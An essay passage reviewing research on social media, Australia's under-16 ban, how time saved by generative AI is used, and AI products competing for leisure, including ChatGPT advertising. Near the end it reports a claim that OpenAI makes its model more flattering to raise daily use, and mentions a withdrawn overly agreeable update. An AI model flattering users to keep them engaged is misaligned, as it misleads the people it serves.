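If a company moved its users down this table, sessions would more than triple in length while each user got less out of them. In the last row, a user who thought about it would not open the app, so viewing would fall from 34 posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern in general form, with engagement rising steadily until people quit "cold turkey."

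More engagement is not always bad in the model. If the company found nine more posts as good as the first ten, the user would also view 19, but the gain would be 38 instead of 11. A researcher who measured only minutes could not tell the two cases apart.

In the model, people's reflective judgment is the correct one, which is disputable. People who say they ought to read more may prefer funny videos and only feel guilty about it. A theory also can't be used to measure how many real people resemble its users. Experiments that remove the product come closer to measuring that.

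### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the 1,661 people who had asked for less than $102 and offered them that amount to stay off Facebook. About 90 percent of those offered the money did so.

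In one study, leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People also spent less time on other social media and less time online generally, possibly because someone who picks up the phone to check one app often goes on to others. They spent more time offline, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Participants compared their time use with what was usual for them instead of keeping diaries, so the study shows which activities grew but not how much of the hour went to each.

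People who gave up Facebook spent some of the freed hour watching television, but they also spent more time with other people. People who are laid off, on average, spend little of their extra time socializing. The difference may be because people use Facebook mostly in the evenings and on weekends, when their friends are also free.

The people who left Facebook also spent about 15 percent less time on the news. They knew less about current events at the end of the month, and their political views were less polarized.

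Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that a month off Facebook improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. They put this at 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. When they asked about mood by text message during the month, they found no statistically significant gain. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that staying away for six weeks before the 2020 election improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These gains are real, but most people would find them hard to notice.

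The 2018 experiment left out the roughly 40 percent of volunteers who wanted $102 or more to give up Facebook for a month, and they are probably the people who would miss it most. Participants knew they could return afterward, so they had little reason to join a club or buy a guitar. Yet several weeks after the break, they were still using the Facebook app about 22 percent less than the control group.

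### Two weeks without mobile internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. This is a broader restriction than deactivating Facebook, which leaves every other app available. Participants could still call, text and go online from a computer. One group used the blocker for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so the second group served as the comparison during the first two weeks.

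People in the first group cut their phone use from over five hours a day to under three. They said they spent more time socializing in person, exercising and being in nature. Castelo and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in well-being to these changes.

The researchers measured attention with a test instead of relying on self-reports. Participants watched pictures fade into one another and had to respond to city scenes but not to mountains. Blocking mobile internet improved their scores by about as much as being ten years younger would. Symptoms of depression fell by more than the typical effect in antidepressant trials. That comparison favors the block, because drug trials subtract the placebo effect, while people who give up mobile internet know they have done so and probably expect to feel better.

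The most quoted result is that 91 percent of participants improved in at least one of three areas: attention, mental health or well-being. This means little, because about 88 percent would do so by chance if each score were as likely to rise as to fall and the three moved independently. The average differences between the groups are much better evidence.

The block was also hard to keep up. Although the participants had volunteered for the study, only about a quarter had the block switched on for at least ten of the fourteen days.

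Using a phone less may work better than giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that randomly assigned people to stop using their smartphones for a week, use them for an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both changes increased life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but after four months the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Participants estimated their own phone use, and such estimates tend to be inaccurate.

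### The reply that people choose these products

Social media companies can answer that billions of people choose to use their products every day. The Facebook experiment partly supports them. Participants valued four weeks of Facebook at $180 on average, which comes to about $31 billion across an estimated 172 million American users. Most of the people who had left Facebook also went back. Companies also say they don't put time spent on their products above everything else. In early 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that showing fewer viral videos and making other changes had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That was about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

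The reply is weaker if people often use the products more than they mean to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for habit formation and self-control problems, which economists associate with addiction. Habit formation means that using something now makes a person use it more later (Brookings, *Digital addiction*). A self-control problem means that people intend to cut down but fail to when the time comes.

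The experiment ran in 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) puts the number of participants at 1,933 and describes two treatments, which ran over a series of three-week periods:

- To test for habits, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use, but only for three weeks.
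- To test for self-control problems, they gave some people a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, which users usually could not override at once. Nobody paid them to use it.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day and also weakened the habit. After the payments ended, people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

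The time limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 percent. This is the better evidence against the industry's reply, because someone who already uses an app exactly as much as they want to has no reason to restrict it. If the effect of a charge is proportional to its size, a charge of about a dollar an hour would have reduced use by the same amount.

The participants also planned poorly for their own habits. The researchers told them about the payments three weeks in advance. Anyone who understood that scrolling today leads to more scrolling next month would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. Allcott and colleagues concluded that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

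Their model combines these results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day for these participants. This is nearly twice the effect of the time limits, partly because the model includes habits, so each day's unwanted minutes add to the next day's. The 31 percent estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the 16 percent figure does. The apps counted as "social media" also include web browsers, and many people were spending unusual amounts of time at home in 2020.

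Even if the estimate is right, people would still choose more than two-thirds of their social media time on reflection. They would then be using feeds mostly because they like them, as the companies say, and better products would partly explain why computing is a leisure luxury. But the remaining 48 minutes a day is more than Americans spend socializing face to face.

### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

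Even people with good self-control may use a product without being glad that it exists. A student may be on Instagram only because everyone else is. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to luxury brands, which people may buy to avoid looking poor. Both kinds of product make life worse for people who don't have them, and measuring their value by what users would pay leaves out this harm.

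To measure it, they asked college students two questions with real money at stake. The first was how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. The second was how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for other students to deactivate their accounts too. The table gives users' average answers in the 2023 version of the study.

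| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

The second row reverses the conclusion a standard study would draw from the first row alone, that TikTok makes its users better off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which active users keep using something they would prefer not to exist. Students without accounts would also pay for others to leave, on average $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

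College students are unusual in how close together they live and how much they care about what their peers are doing, so a retired couple who use Facebook to see pictures of their grandchildren might answer very differently. The students were also predicting how they would feel about a campus without TikTok, which few of them had experienced. They may have imagined evenings with friends and underestimated the time they would spend watching television.

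The trap also affects the other experiments. Someone who quits Facebook on their own loses touch with people who are still on it, and their friends may be on their phones during the hour this frees up. If a whole town quit, people would lose less contact and find more company. Experiments on scattered individuals may therefore underestimate both the benefits of a shared break and the time people would spend together.

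### Australia's under-16 restriction

A law can remove a product from a whole group at once, as the students said they would like. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Facebook and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children who have an account are not breaking the law, and they can still watch some platforms without one.

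The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first official results. The regulator surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and about three months afterward.

| Share of children (%) | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9 | 81.5 |
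| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5 | 52.3 |
| Played video games online every day | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Thought that children without social media were missing out | 43.3 | 36.3 |

The children did not report using social media less often than before, and about three in five still used it at least daily. In the second survey, those who used it estimated spending 2 hours 9 minutes on it on a school day and almost 4 hours on a weekend day. The first survey had no question about hours, so it is unclear whether they had fallen.

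Children's offline activities hardly changed. They reported as much sport, art, music and time with friends and family as before, and their sleep, self-esteem and well-being were also stable. They did homework more often, but the season probably explains this, because the first survey took place around the end of the school year. The survey had no comparison group, so the season may also explain part of the rise in messaging and gaming.

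These results show little about what children do without social media, because few of the children went without it. Thirteen percent had an account before the law and none afterward, but most of these children still used a restricted platform without their own account. Only 3 percent of all the children, about 25, went from having an account to not using the platforms at all. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Use may also have been higher than the survey suggests, because children who hide it from their parents may hide it from a survey too. Among children who reported using social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23 to 33 percent.

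A separate University of Newcastle study, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, found much the same. After three months, more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19 percent said they had used a fake account. Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* reports that daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15 but stayed the same among those aged 12 and 13. The researchers found no clear evidence of a sudden change in social media use at age 16, when the law stops applying. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that the sample was small, that the adolescents reported their own use, and that three months is too short to judge such a law.

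Children's beliefs about their peers changed more than their own behavior. The share who said that most children their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, and one teenager told the regulator, "I am not missing out as much." If the fear of missing out keeps people on a platform, as it seems to for many college students, this change in belief could eventually matter more than the closed accounts. However, the change may also reflect months of public discussion about the law, and 65 percent of the children said the law had made no difference to them.

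Social media companies urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data* (2026). The regulator blames the companies for the ban's small effect. It is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

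In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) still reported the March–April figures. Court challenges to the law were due to be heard in November. The regulator plans further surveys through late 2027 and will also record how some participants use their phones.

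## Where the time saved by generative AI has gone so far

Employers in the four-day-week trials agreed to give their employees a free day. Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text or code on request) saves time in scattered minutes, and usually nobody has decided in advance who gets them. An office worker who finishes a report at three o'clock instead of four could go home, take a longer break or start another report, but only the first two would give her more free time. No employer can claim time saved at home, but researchers find it harder to track how people use it.

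### Longer breaks in Korea

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8 percent had used generative AI for work, and 37.4 percent had done so in the past week. Respondents reported the hours they worked, excluding breaks and idle time. They chose their main tasks from a list and estimated how much time AI had saved or added on each. They also estimated their current output, with their output before AI set at 100.

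People who had used AI in the past week cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The saving across the whole workforce was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost nothing, and a few took longer. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8 percent) and in preparing teaching materials (9.8 percent).

People who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, and 36 percent of users said their output had fallen. The share of work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, because many have a fixed amount to produce and gain nothing by exceeding it.

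Their figures support only part of that conclusion. If workers had spent all of the 3.8 percent on breaks, on-the-job leisure would have risen by about three points. It rose by at most half that, so at least half of the saved time must have gone to shorter days or other tasks. The output question could also miss extra work because it covers each task separately. For example, an engineer who saves an hour on documentation and spends it with a client has not written more documentation. People also estimated both their time and their output from memory, and their errors could hide a real link between the two.

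The breaks still seem to have improved job satisfaction. Among people whose output had changed by the same amount, those who saved 10 percent of their working time rated the change in their job satisfaction about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than those who saved none. Korean AI users appear to have gained some of the slack that Femma's staff lost when their week got shorter, but in breaks too short for most hobbies.

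### More tasks in Denmark

In Denmark, by contrast, 85 percent of chatbot users said they moved the time they saved to other job tasks, about 30 percent said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. These figures come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations that chatbots can readily help with, including teaching, accounting, journalism and software development. The average user saved 2.8 percent of working time, just over an hour a week, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*.

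AI also created work. Even in workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 12 percent of users said the tools had given them new workloads. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 18 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. The time students save can therefore add to their teachers' work, which a survey of AI users alone would miss.

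Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found no difference in earnings or recorded hours, ruling out average effects larger than 2 percent. Users therefore did not turn the whole 2.8 percent saving into shorter paid hours. But the records would not show longer breaks or changes in unpaid evening work, and people may be reluctant to say in a survey that they spent the saved time on a walk.

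### Longer hours in American diaries

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was associated with more work and less leisure. According to Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang began the study after noticing that ChatGPT left her with more to catch up on and hearing the same from doctors, lawyers and investment bankers.

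The study uses American time diaries collected between 2004 and 2023 from about 124,000 people outside the technology industry. The diaries don't record who used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was to AI. They had an AI model compare descriptions of the occupation's tasks with about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents. Management analysts were among the most exposed, and barbers and dancers were among the least.

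After ChatGPT came out, moving from an occupation at the 25th percentile of this ranking to one at the 75th was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. People spent less time on leisure, mainly relaxing, socializing and traveling, so screen time made up a larger share of the leisure that remained.

An effect of 3.75 hours a week is hard to believe. The diaries cover only one full year after the release, when few people used ChatGPT at work (12 percent of employed Americans, according to a Pew Research survey in July 2023). Even if that share was 20 points higher in the more exposed occupations, each additional user would have had to work almost 19 more hours a week to produce that average. Non-users could have worked longer too, for example to keep up with rivals, but it is more likely that something else changed for office workers in 2023. Over the whole period, the difference was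 2.25 hours a week, and about half of that remained after controls for permanent differences between occupations, which is a more plausible size.

The Korean and American results can both be true. Diaries usually count breaks at a desk as work, so workdays and the breaks within them could both get longer.

Newer evidence comes from software development, where AI has advanced fastest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks developers at one company with a "2x mandate," apparently a demand to double output. After adopting AI, they were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity that fell far outside their usual hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. These measures overstate any increase in hours, because each extra piece of code leaves a time stamp, and someone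 who submits twice as much in the same eight hours will probably have an earlier first time stamp and a later last one. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the developers worked shorter days.

### Who keeps a saved hour

Contracts explain much of the difference between these cases. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for a translation from five hours to four. A salaried translator with a fixed workload gains an hour. If her manager gives her more documents to fill it, her employer gains the hour instead. If she is paid by the hour, she gets the hour off but loses a fifth of her pay. If she is paid by the page, she can take the hour off or use it to earn more, until competitors with the same software push down the price of a page.

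Jiang and colleagues analyze this with a standard economic model in which an employer can't observe a worker's effort directly. The employer sees only output *X*, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and pays *α* + *βX*, a fixed sum plus a share of output. In the textbook version, the employer's best choice of *β* and the effort *e* that the worker then puts in are

*β* = *m*² ÷ (*m*² + *rcσ*²)  and  *e* = *βm* ÷ *c*

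Here *m* is how much a unit of effort produces, *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes a burden, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the amount of luck in measured output. If all four equal 1, then *β* and effort are both 0.5. AI can change this in two ways:

- If it makes the worker 20 percent more productive, *β* rises to 0.59 and effort to 0.71, since each hour now earns more.
- If it measures work more accurately and halves the luck, *β* and effort both rise to 0.67.

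Both changes lengthen the working day. Whether the worker benefits depends on the fixed sum *α*, which the employer only has to set high enough to match the worker's next best job. If AI also improves the worker's other job offers, the employer has to pay more. People who are better off usually want more leisure, so this shortens the day again. If other offers stay the same, the worker puts in more effort and is no better off.

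Three patterns in the American data fit this account. Hours rose most where a few employers dominated hiring for an occupation in a region, leaving workers little choice of job. They also rose more in industries where firms compete hard for customers, pass the gains on as lower prices or better service, and have little left to share with staff. When many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose most in the remote-capable jobs that were most exposed to AI monitoring tools.

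The model also explains why Korean workers could keep part of the time they saved. Workers with a fixed quota earn nothing for extra output, and an employer who can't see how long a task took can't reclaim the time saved. Better monitoring would make that time harder to keep.

Workers expect different outcomes. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), five IT workers thought AI would shorten their hours, while another expected to work just as long on newly added tasks. Six people whose work depends on when customers arrive expected no change. One worker feared that shorter hours would mean lower wages.

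### Leisure on home computers

At home, people decide for themselves how to use the time they save on tasks like searching for a flight or filling in a form. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) is the largest study of how they use it. It draws on records from Comscore, a company that gives people free software and similar rewards for letting it track every website they visit on a home computer. The data cover about 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, but the main estimates compare 2022 with 2024 and use 42,886 of them.

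An AI model sorted 160,000 websites by their main use. Productive sites, used for tasks such as shopping, education, job searches and health, took up about 55 percent of browsing time in 2021. Google was the largest of these. Mixed sites, led by YouTube, took up about 27 percent. Leisure sites such as Facebook, Instagram and ESPN, together with advertising platforms, took up less than a fifth.

By the end of 2024, 16 percent of households had visited ChatGPT. The share was 24 percent among households headed by someone 34 or younger and 11 percent among those headed by someone in the oldest group, according to Stanford's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI's benefits*.

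Comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not affect later browsing in any other way. Their steps were:

1. For each website, an AI model listed five main activities and judged how many of them ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five, and Facebook scored zero.
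2. They measured each household's exposure as the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five. The average was 10.7 percent.
3. They tested whether exposure predicted who adopted ChatGPT. It did, with 20 percent of the most exposed third of households using it by the end of 2024, compared with 12 percent of the least exposed third.
4. They measured how much more the exposed households had changed their browsing and attributed the whole difference to ChatGPT.

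A household with about 2.7 times the exposure of another was 1.9 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing grew by 2.9 percent more. If ChatGPT is the only reason for that extra growth, all of it must come from the 1.9 percent of households that adopted because of their exposure. The last step, dividing 0.029 by 0.019, gives about 1.5, or 150 log points, a scale on which 100 log points means multiplying by 2.7. The adopters' leisure browsing would therefore have grown to about 4.5 times its previous level. The table compares this method with a simple comparison of users and non-users of similar age, income and location.

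| Change in browsing, 2022 to 2024 | Effect of ChatGPT, using the instrument | Effect on share of browsing (points) | Users compared with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 3.5 times as much | – | +66% |
| Leisure sites | 4.5 times as much | +30.7 | +48% |
| Productive sites | +1% | −21.5 | +71% |
| Mixed sites | −25% (not significant) | −9.2 | +50% |

Blank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT helped people finish online chores faster and that they spent the time saved on leisure. Their best evidence is how people browsed in the half hours when they used ChatGPT. They spent 80 percent of that time on productive sites, 25 points more than similar non-users browsing at the same time of day, and 8 percent on leisure sites. People therefore used ChatGPT mostly for tasks, at least on home computers. Adopting ChatGPT also cut the share of browsing spent on search engines by 18 points and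 on news by 4, and raised the share spent on games by 10. Social media's share hardly changed.

### Problems with the estimate

The simple comparison in the last column gives almost the opposite result. Users increased their productive browsing more than their leisure browsing, so the conclusion about leisure depends on the instrument.

The instrument is sensible. In the year before ChatGPT came out, browsing followed similar trends in more exposed and less exposed households, and the changes began only in 2024, when adoption was rising fastest. But the method fails if exposure affected leisure browsing in any way other than through visits to the ChatGPT website. For example, many of the highest-scoring sites are for students, and someone who was a student in 2021 may have left school by 2024 and have more time for games. Blank and colleagues control for how much each household used different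 types of sites, which should remove some of this effect. Google also began showing AI-written summaries in its search results, which could save time for exposed households that never opened ChatGPT.

A more serious problem is that the Comscore data leave out phone use, so a household that used ChatGPT only on a phone counts as a non-user. A survey in the second half of 2024 found that about 35 percent of people had used generative AI outside work, twice the share in the Comscore data. If exposure raised adoption by twice as much as the data show, the same extra leisure would be spread over twice as many adopters. The effect per adopter would fall from 151 log points to about 76, or from 4.5 times as much leisure browsing to 2.1 times.

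The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from an 11 percent increase to a roughly 18-fold one. For productive browsing, described as unchanged, it runs from a fall of about 60 percent to almost a tripling. For low-income households, the estimate implies a 93-fold rise in leisure browsing, which would turn ten minutes a day into more than fifteen hours.

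The figures for the whole sample don't fit together well either. Leisure sites took up less than a fifth of browsing time, so if time on them grew to 4.5 times its old level while productive browsing stayed the same, total browsing would rise by about 60 percent at most, not to 3.5 times its old level. A 60 percent rise is within the margin of error. It seems reasonable to believe that leisure's share of computer time grew, but not to rely on the size of the increase.

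### How much time ChatGPT saved at home

The claim that ChatGPT made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at online chores is inferred from these browsing times, since nobody timed the chores. Blank and colleagues adapted the time-allocation model that Aguiar and colleagues used to measure how much video games improved. They first estimated how people divide extra time online between leisure and productive browsing by looking at rainy periods, when people stay in and browse more. A 1 percent rise in total browsing went with a 1.37 percent rise in leisure browsing and a 0.93 percent rise in productive browsing.

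By this pattern, a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should come with a rise of about 102 in productive browsing, but productive browsing rose by only 1. Blank and colleagues attribute the gap of 101 log points, equivalent to 175 percent, to people getting the same tasks done in less time. Schubert writes in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* (Augmented Returns) that different assumptions "almost always imply very large efficiency gains."

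That conclusion is too strong, because the 175 percent figure assumes that ChatGPT made leisure browsing no more efficient. If ChatGPT helped with leisure a quarter as much as with chores, the figure could be anywhere from 174 percent down to 2 percent, depending on how quickly people tire of an activity, which cannot be determined from the data.

The published percentages are also scaled down from the speedups in the model, because a speedup there has little effect on browsing if people respond by doing more chores. Undoing the scaling with the paper's own numbers implies that chores became roughly 24 to 32 times as fast, so an hour's task would take about two minutes. That may be true of some tasks, such as Blank and colleagues' example of a leaking tap, where a chatbot's two-minute answer could replace half an hour of forums and videos. It isn't believable as an average for everything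 people do on Google, Amazon and their children's school websites. The most likely explanation is that the estimated rise in leisure browsing is too large, which inflates everything calculated from it.

The extra leisure is also hard to treat as time saved because productive browsing did not fall. The added minutes on leisure sites must have come from something the software does not record, such as television, sleep, work, a phone or time with other people. Schubert's explanation, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, is that time online "becomes more attractive" once chores go faster. If so, ChatGPT may have drawn people to their computers as well as saving them time there.

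### From leisure sites to a better life

Blank and colleagues treat more leisure as a gain in welfare. *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where Blank is a fellow, reports that users spent their extra time posting on Instagram, watching Netflix or relaxing with friends. But Blank and colleagues' study did not record time with friends, and its estimates for social media and entertainment sites were not statistically significant. Games were the only leisure category with a clear increase in time.

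More time on a leisure site doesn't necessarily benefit people. Many of these sites are optimized for engagement, and in the experiments that limited social media use, people chose to restrict their own time on it. An extra hour of gaming may also be worth less to someone who gave up a walk for it than to someone who gave up comparing insurance policies, but their browsing records would look the same. The labels are also rough, since YouTube counts as mixed whether someone is learning the guitar or watching pranks, and all shopping on Amazon counts as productive.

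Blank considers the result mixed because people get through tedious tasks faster but don't seem to spend the extra time learning new skills. The finding about learning is uncertain. The share of browsing spent on education sites rose by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and someone who now studies by asking ChatGPT would spend less time on those sites. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Blank and colleagues advise against using their findings to judge how people spend their unpaid hours overall.

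### What has changed since 2024

The Danish and household data both end in December 2024, when most people used chatbots by asking one question at a time. Today's models can do much more of a task on their own. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, as increasingly made up of long tasks done with little supervision. The typical conversation that produces a blog post in the ordinary chat product takes 13 exchanges, while the typical session in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, involves a single request. People gain little usable time if they have to reply every few minutes, but they might gain an afternoon if they can hand over a whole task. No study has yet measured how people use these longer stretches of time.

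The report does show when people use Claude. Personal conversations make up about 35 percent of use on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common as usual at 6 p.m. Conversations about starting a business peak on weekends, and some people with a four-day week also used their free day to build a business. But the work that people do with Claude on nights and weekends leans toward the tasks of better-paid occupations, which fits Jiang and colleagues' account of work spreading into leisure. The data cover only time spent with Claude, so they cannot show what people do after closing it.

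### What users want the time for

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by the AI itself, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude then assigned each answer to one main category:

| What people most wanted from AI | Share of interviewees |
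|---|---|
| To do better or more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or well-being | 13.7% |
| Help organizing their lives | 13.5% |
| Time for family, hobbies, travel or rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solutions to problems such as disease or poverty | 9.4% |
| To start or grow a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

People who wanted more time mostly described spending it with others or on personal interests. A Colombian office worker said that AI had "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks." A Mexican software engineer could now leave work in time to pick up the children from school, and a Japanese freelancer hoped to read more books. A German complained that AI should do the housework to leave time for painting and poetry, but that it was currently "exactly the other way around."

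These wishes look very different from the games and longer breaks in the other studies. But when people first mentioned productivity, the interviewer often asked what lay behind that answer, which encourages people to mention their families, and few people would tell an interviewer that they hoped for more video games. Femma's staff also got less than they had hoped of what they most wanted.

The interviewees were also people who use Claude and were willing to spend time talking to it about AI. The comparison with browsing records is limited too, because records from a home computer don't show offline time, such as an evening spent cooking with a parent. Some users may be getting what they asked for. When Anthropic asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward what they wanted, 81 percent said yes, but the most common example, given by 32 percent of interviewees, was faster work.

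More users hoped that AI would improve their work than hoped it would give them free time. In a survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, linked to the usage of about 9,700 people, respondents typically hoped AI would take over drudgery and leave them the meaningful parts of their jobs. Moving saved time to other tasks, as most Danish users did, may be what these users wanted, provided the other tasks are better. In Korea, Suh and Oh asked workers which of their tasks gave them a sense of achievement and found that the share of time spent on those tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

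## AI products that compete for leisure time

Chatbots that speed up chores can also fill the time they free. Someone who has just used ChatGPT to fill in a tax form can stay in the same window to argue about films or invent a story. Companies now sell four main kinds of AI product that take up free time: general assistants, companion chatbots, feeds of generated video, and tools for making or learning things. How a company earns money affects whether it gains from longer sessions, from daily visits, or only from being useful enough that people will pay for it.

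### General assistants

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that about 73 percent of messages in July 2025 probably had nothing to do with work, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. The most common requests outside work were for practical guidance (28.8 percent) and information (24.4 percent). Many of these must concern chores, so messages unrelated to work aren't necessarily leisure.

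OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers and, since February 2026, advertising. It limits ads to the free version of ChatGPT and to Go, its $8-a-month plan (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past responses to ads, according to a company statement that Battelle (2026) quotes in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*. The company says that ads don't influence the answers and that it doesn't show them near discussions of health or politics, or to users it believes are under 18.

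ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. In August 2026 it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day that follows Thanksgiving, in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may reflect only a few days of heavy shopping. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in less than $2 per weekly user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year.

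Advertising changes what OpenAI gains from a long conversation. The company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee and asks little is more profitable than one who chats all evening. With free users, each further message is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI is also testing ads that, when clicked, let a person chat with an AI agent that a business has paid for, according to the company's *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

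### Time spent and daily return

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. The company also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. When it announced advertising five months later, it repeated that it does not optimize for time spent.

However, OpenAI also says in the 2025 statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, executives set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo. OpenAI can pursue that goal without making any session longer, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But return visits are also a form of engagement, so using them to guide the product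 is engagement optimization by the usual definition.

Whether return visits are a better measure than minutes depends on why people come back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse takes over only after people have opened an app, so returning would be a sign that they value it. But the *Digital Addiction* experiment found that social media use is habit-forming, and habit can also bring people back. A company that aims to increase its daily users therefore benefits from unwanted habits as well as from a useful product.

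Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who spent two years at OpenAI working partly on how it built and priced its models, resigned over the ads in February 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In an essay reprinted by DT Next, Hitzig argued that OpenAI already optimizes for daily users, "likely" by making the model more flattering, and that advertising would strengthen the pressure to do so. OpenAI released an overly agreeable update in 2025, but it withdrew it and says it has changed how it uses feedback.

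Hitzig also accepts the main argument for ads, that they keep powerful AI available to people who can't pay. Anthropic has promised never to put ads in Claude. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to lengthen conversations, though it still needs customers to use the product often enough that they renew.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

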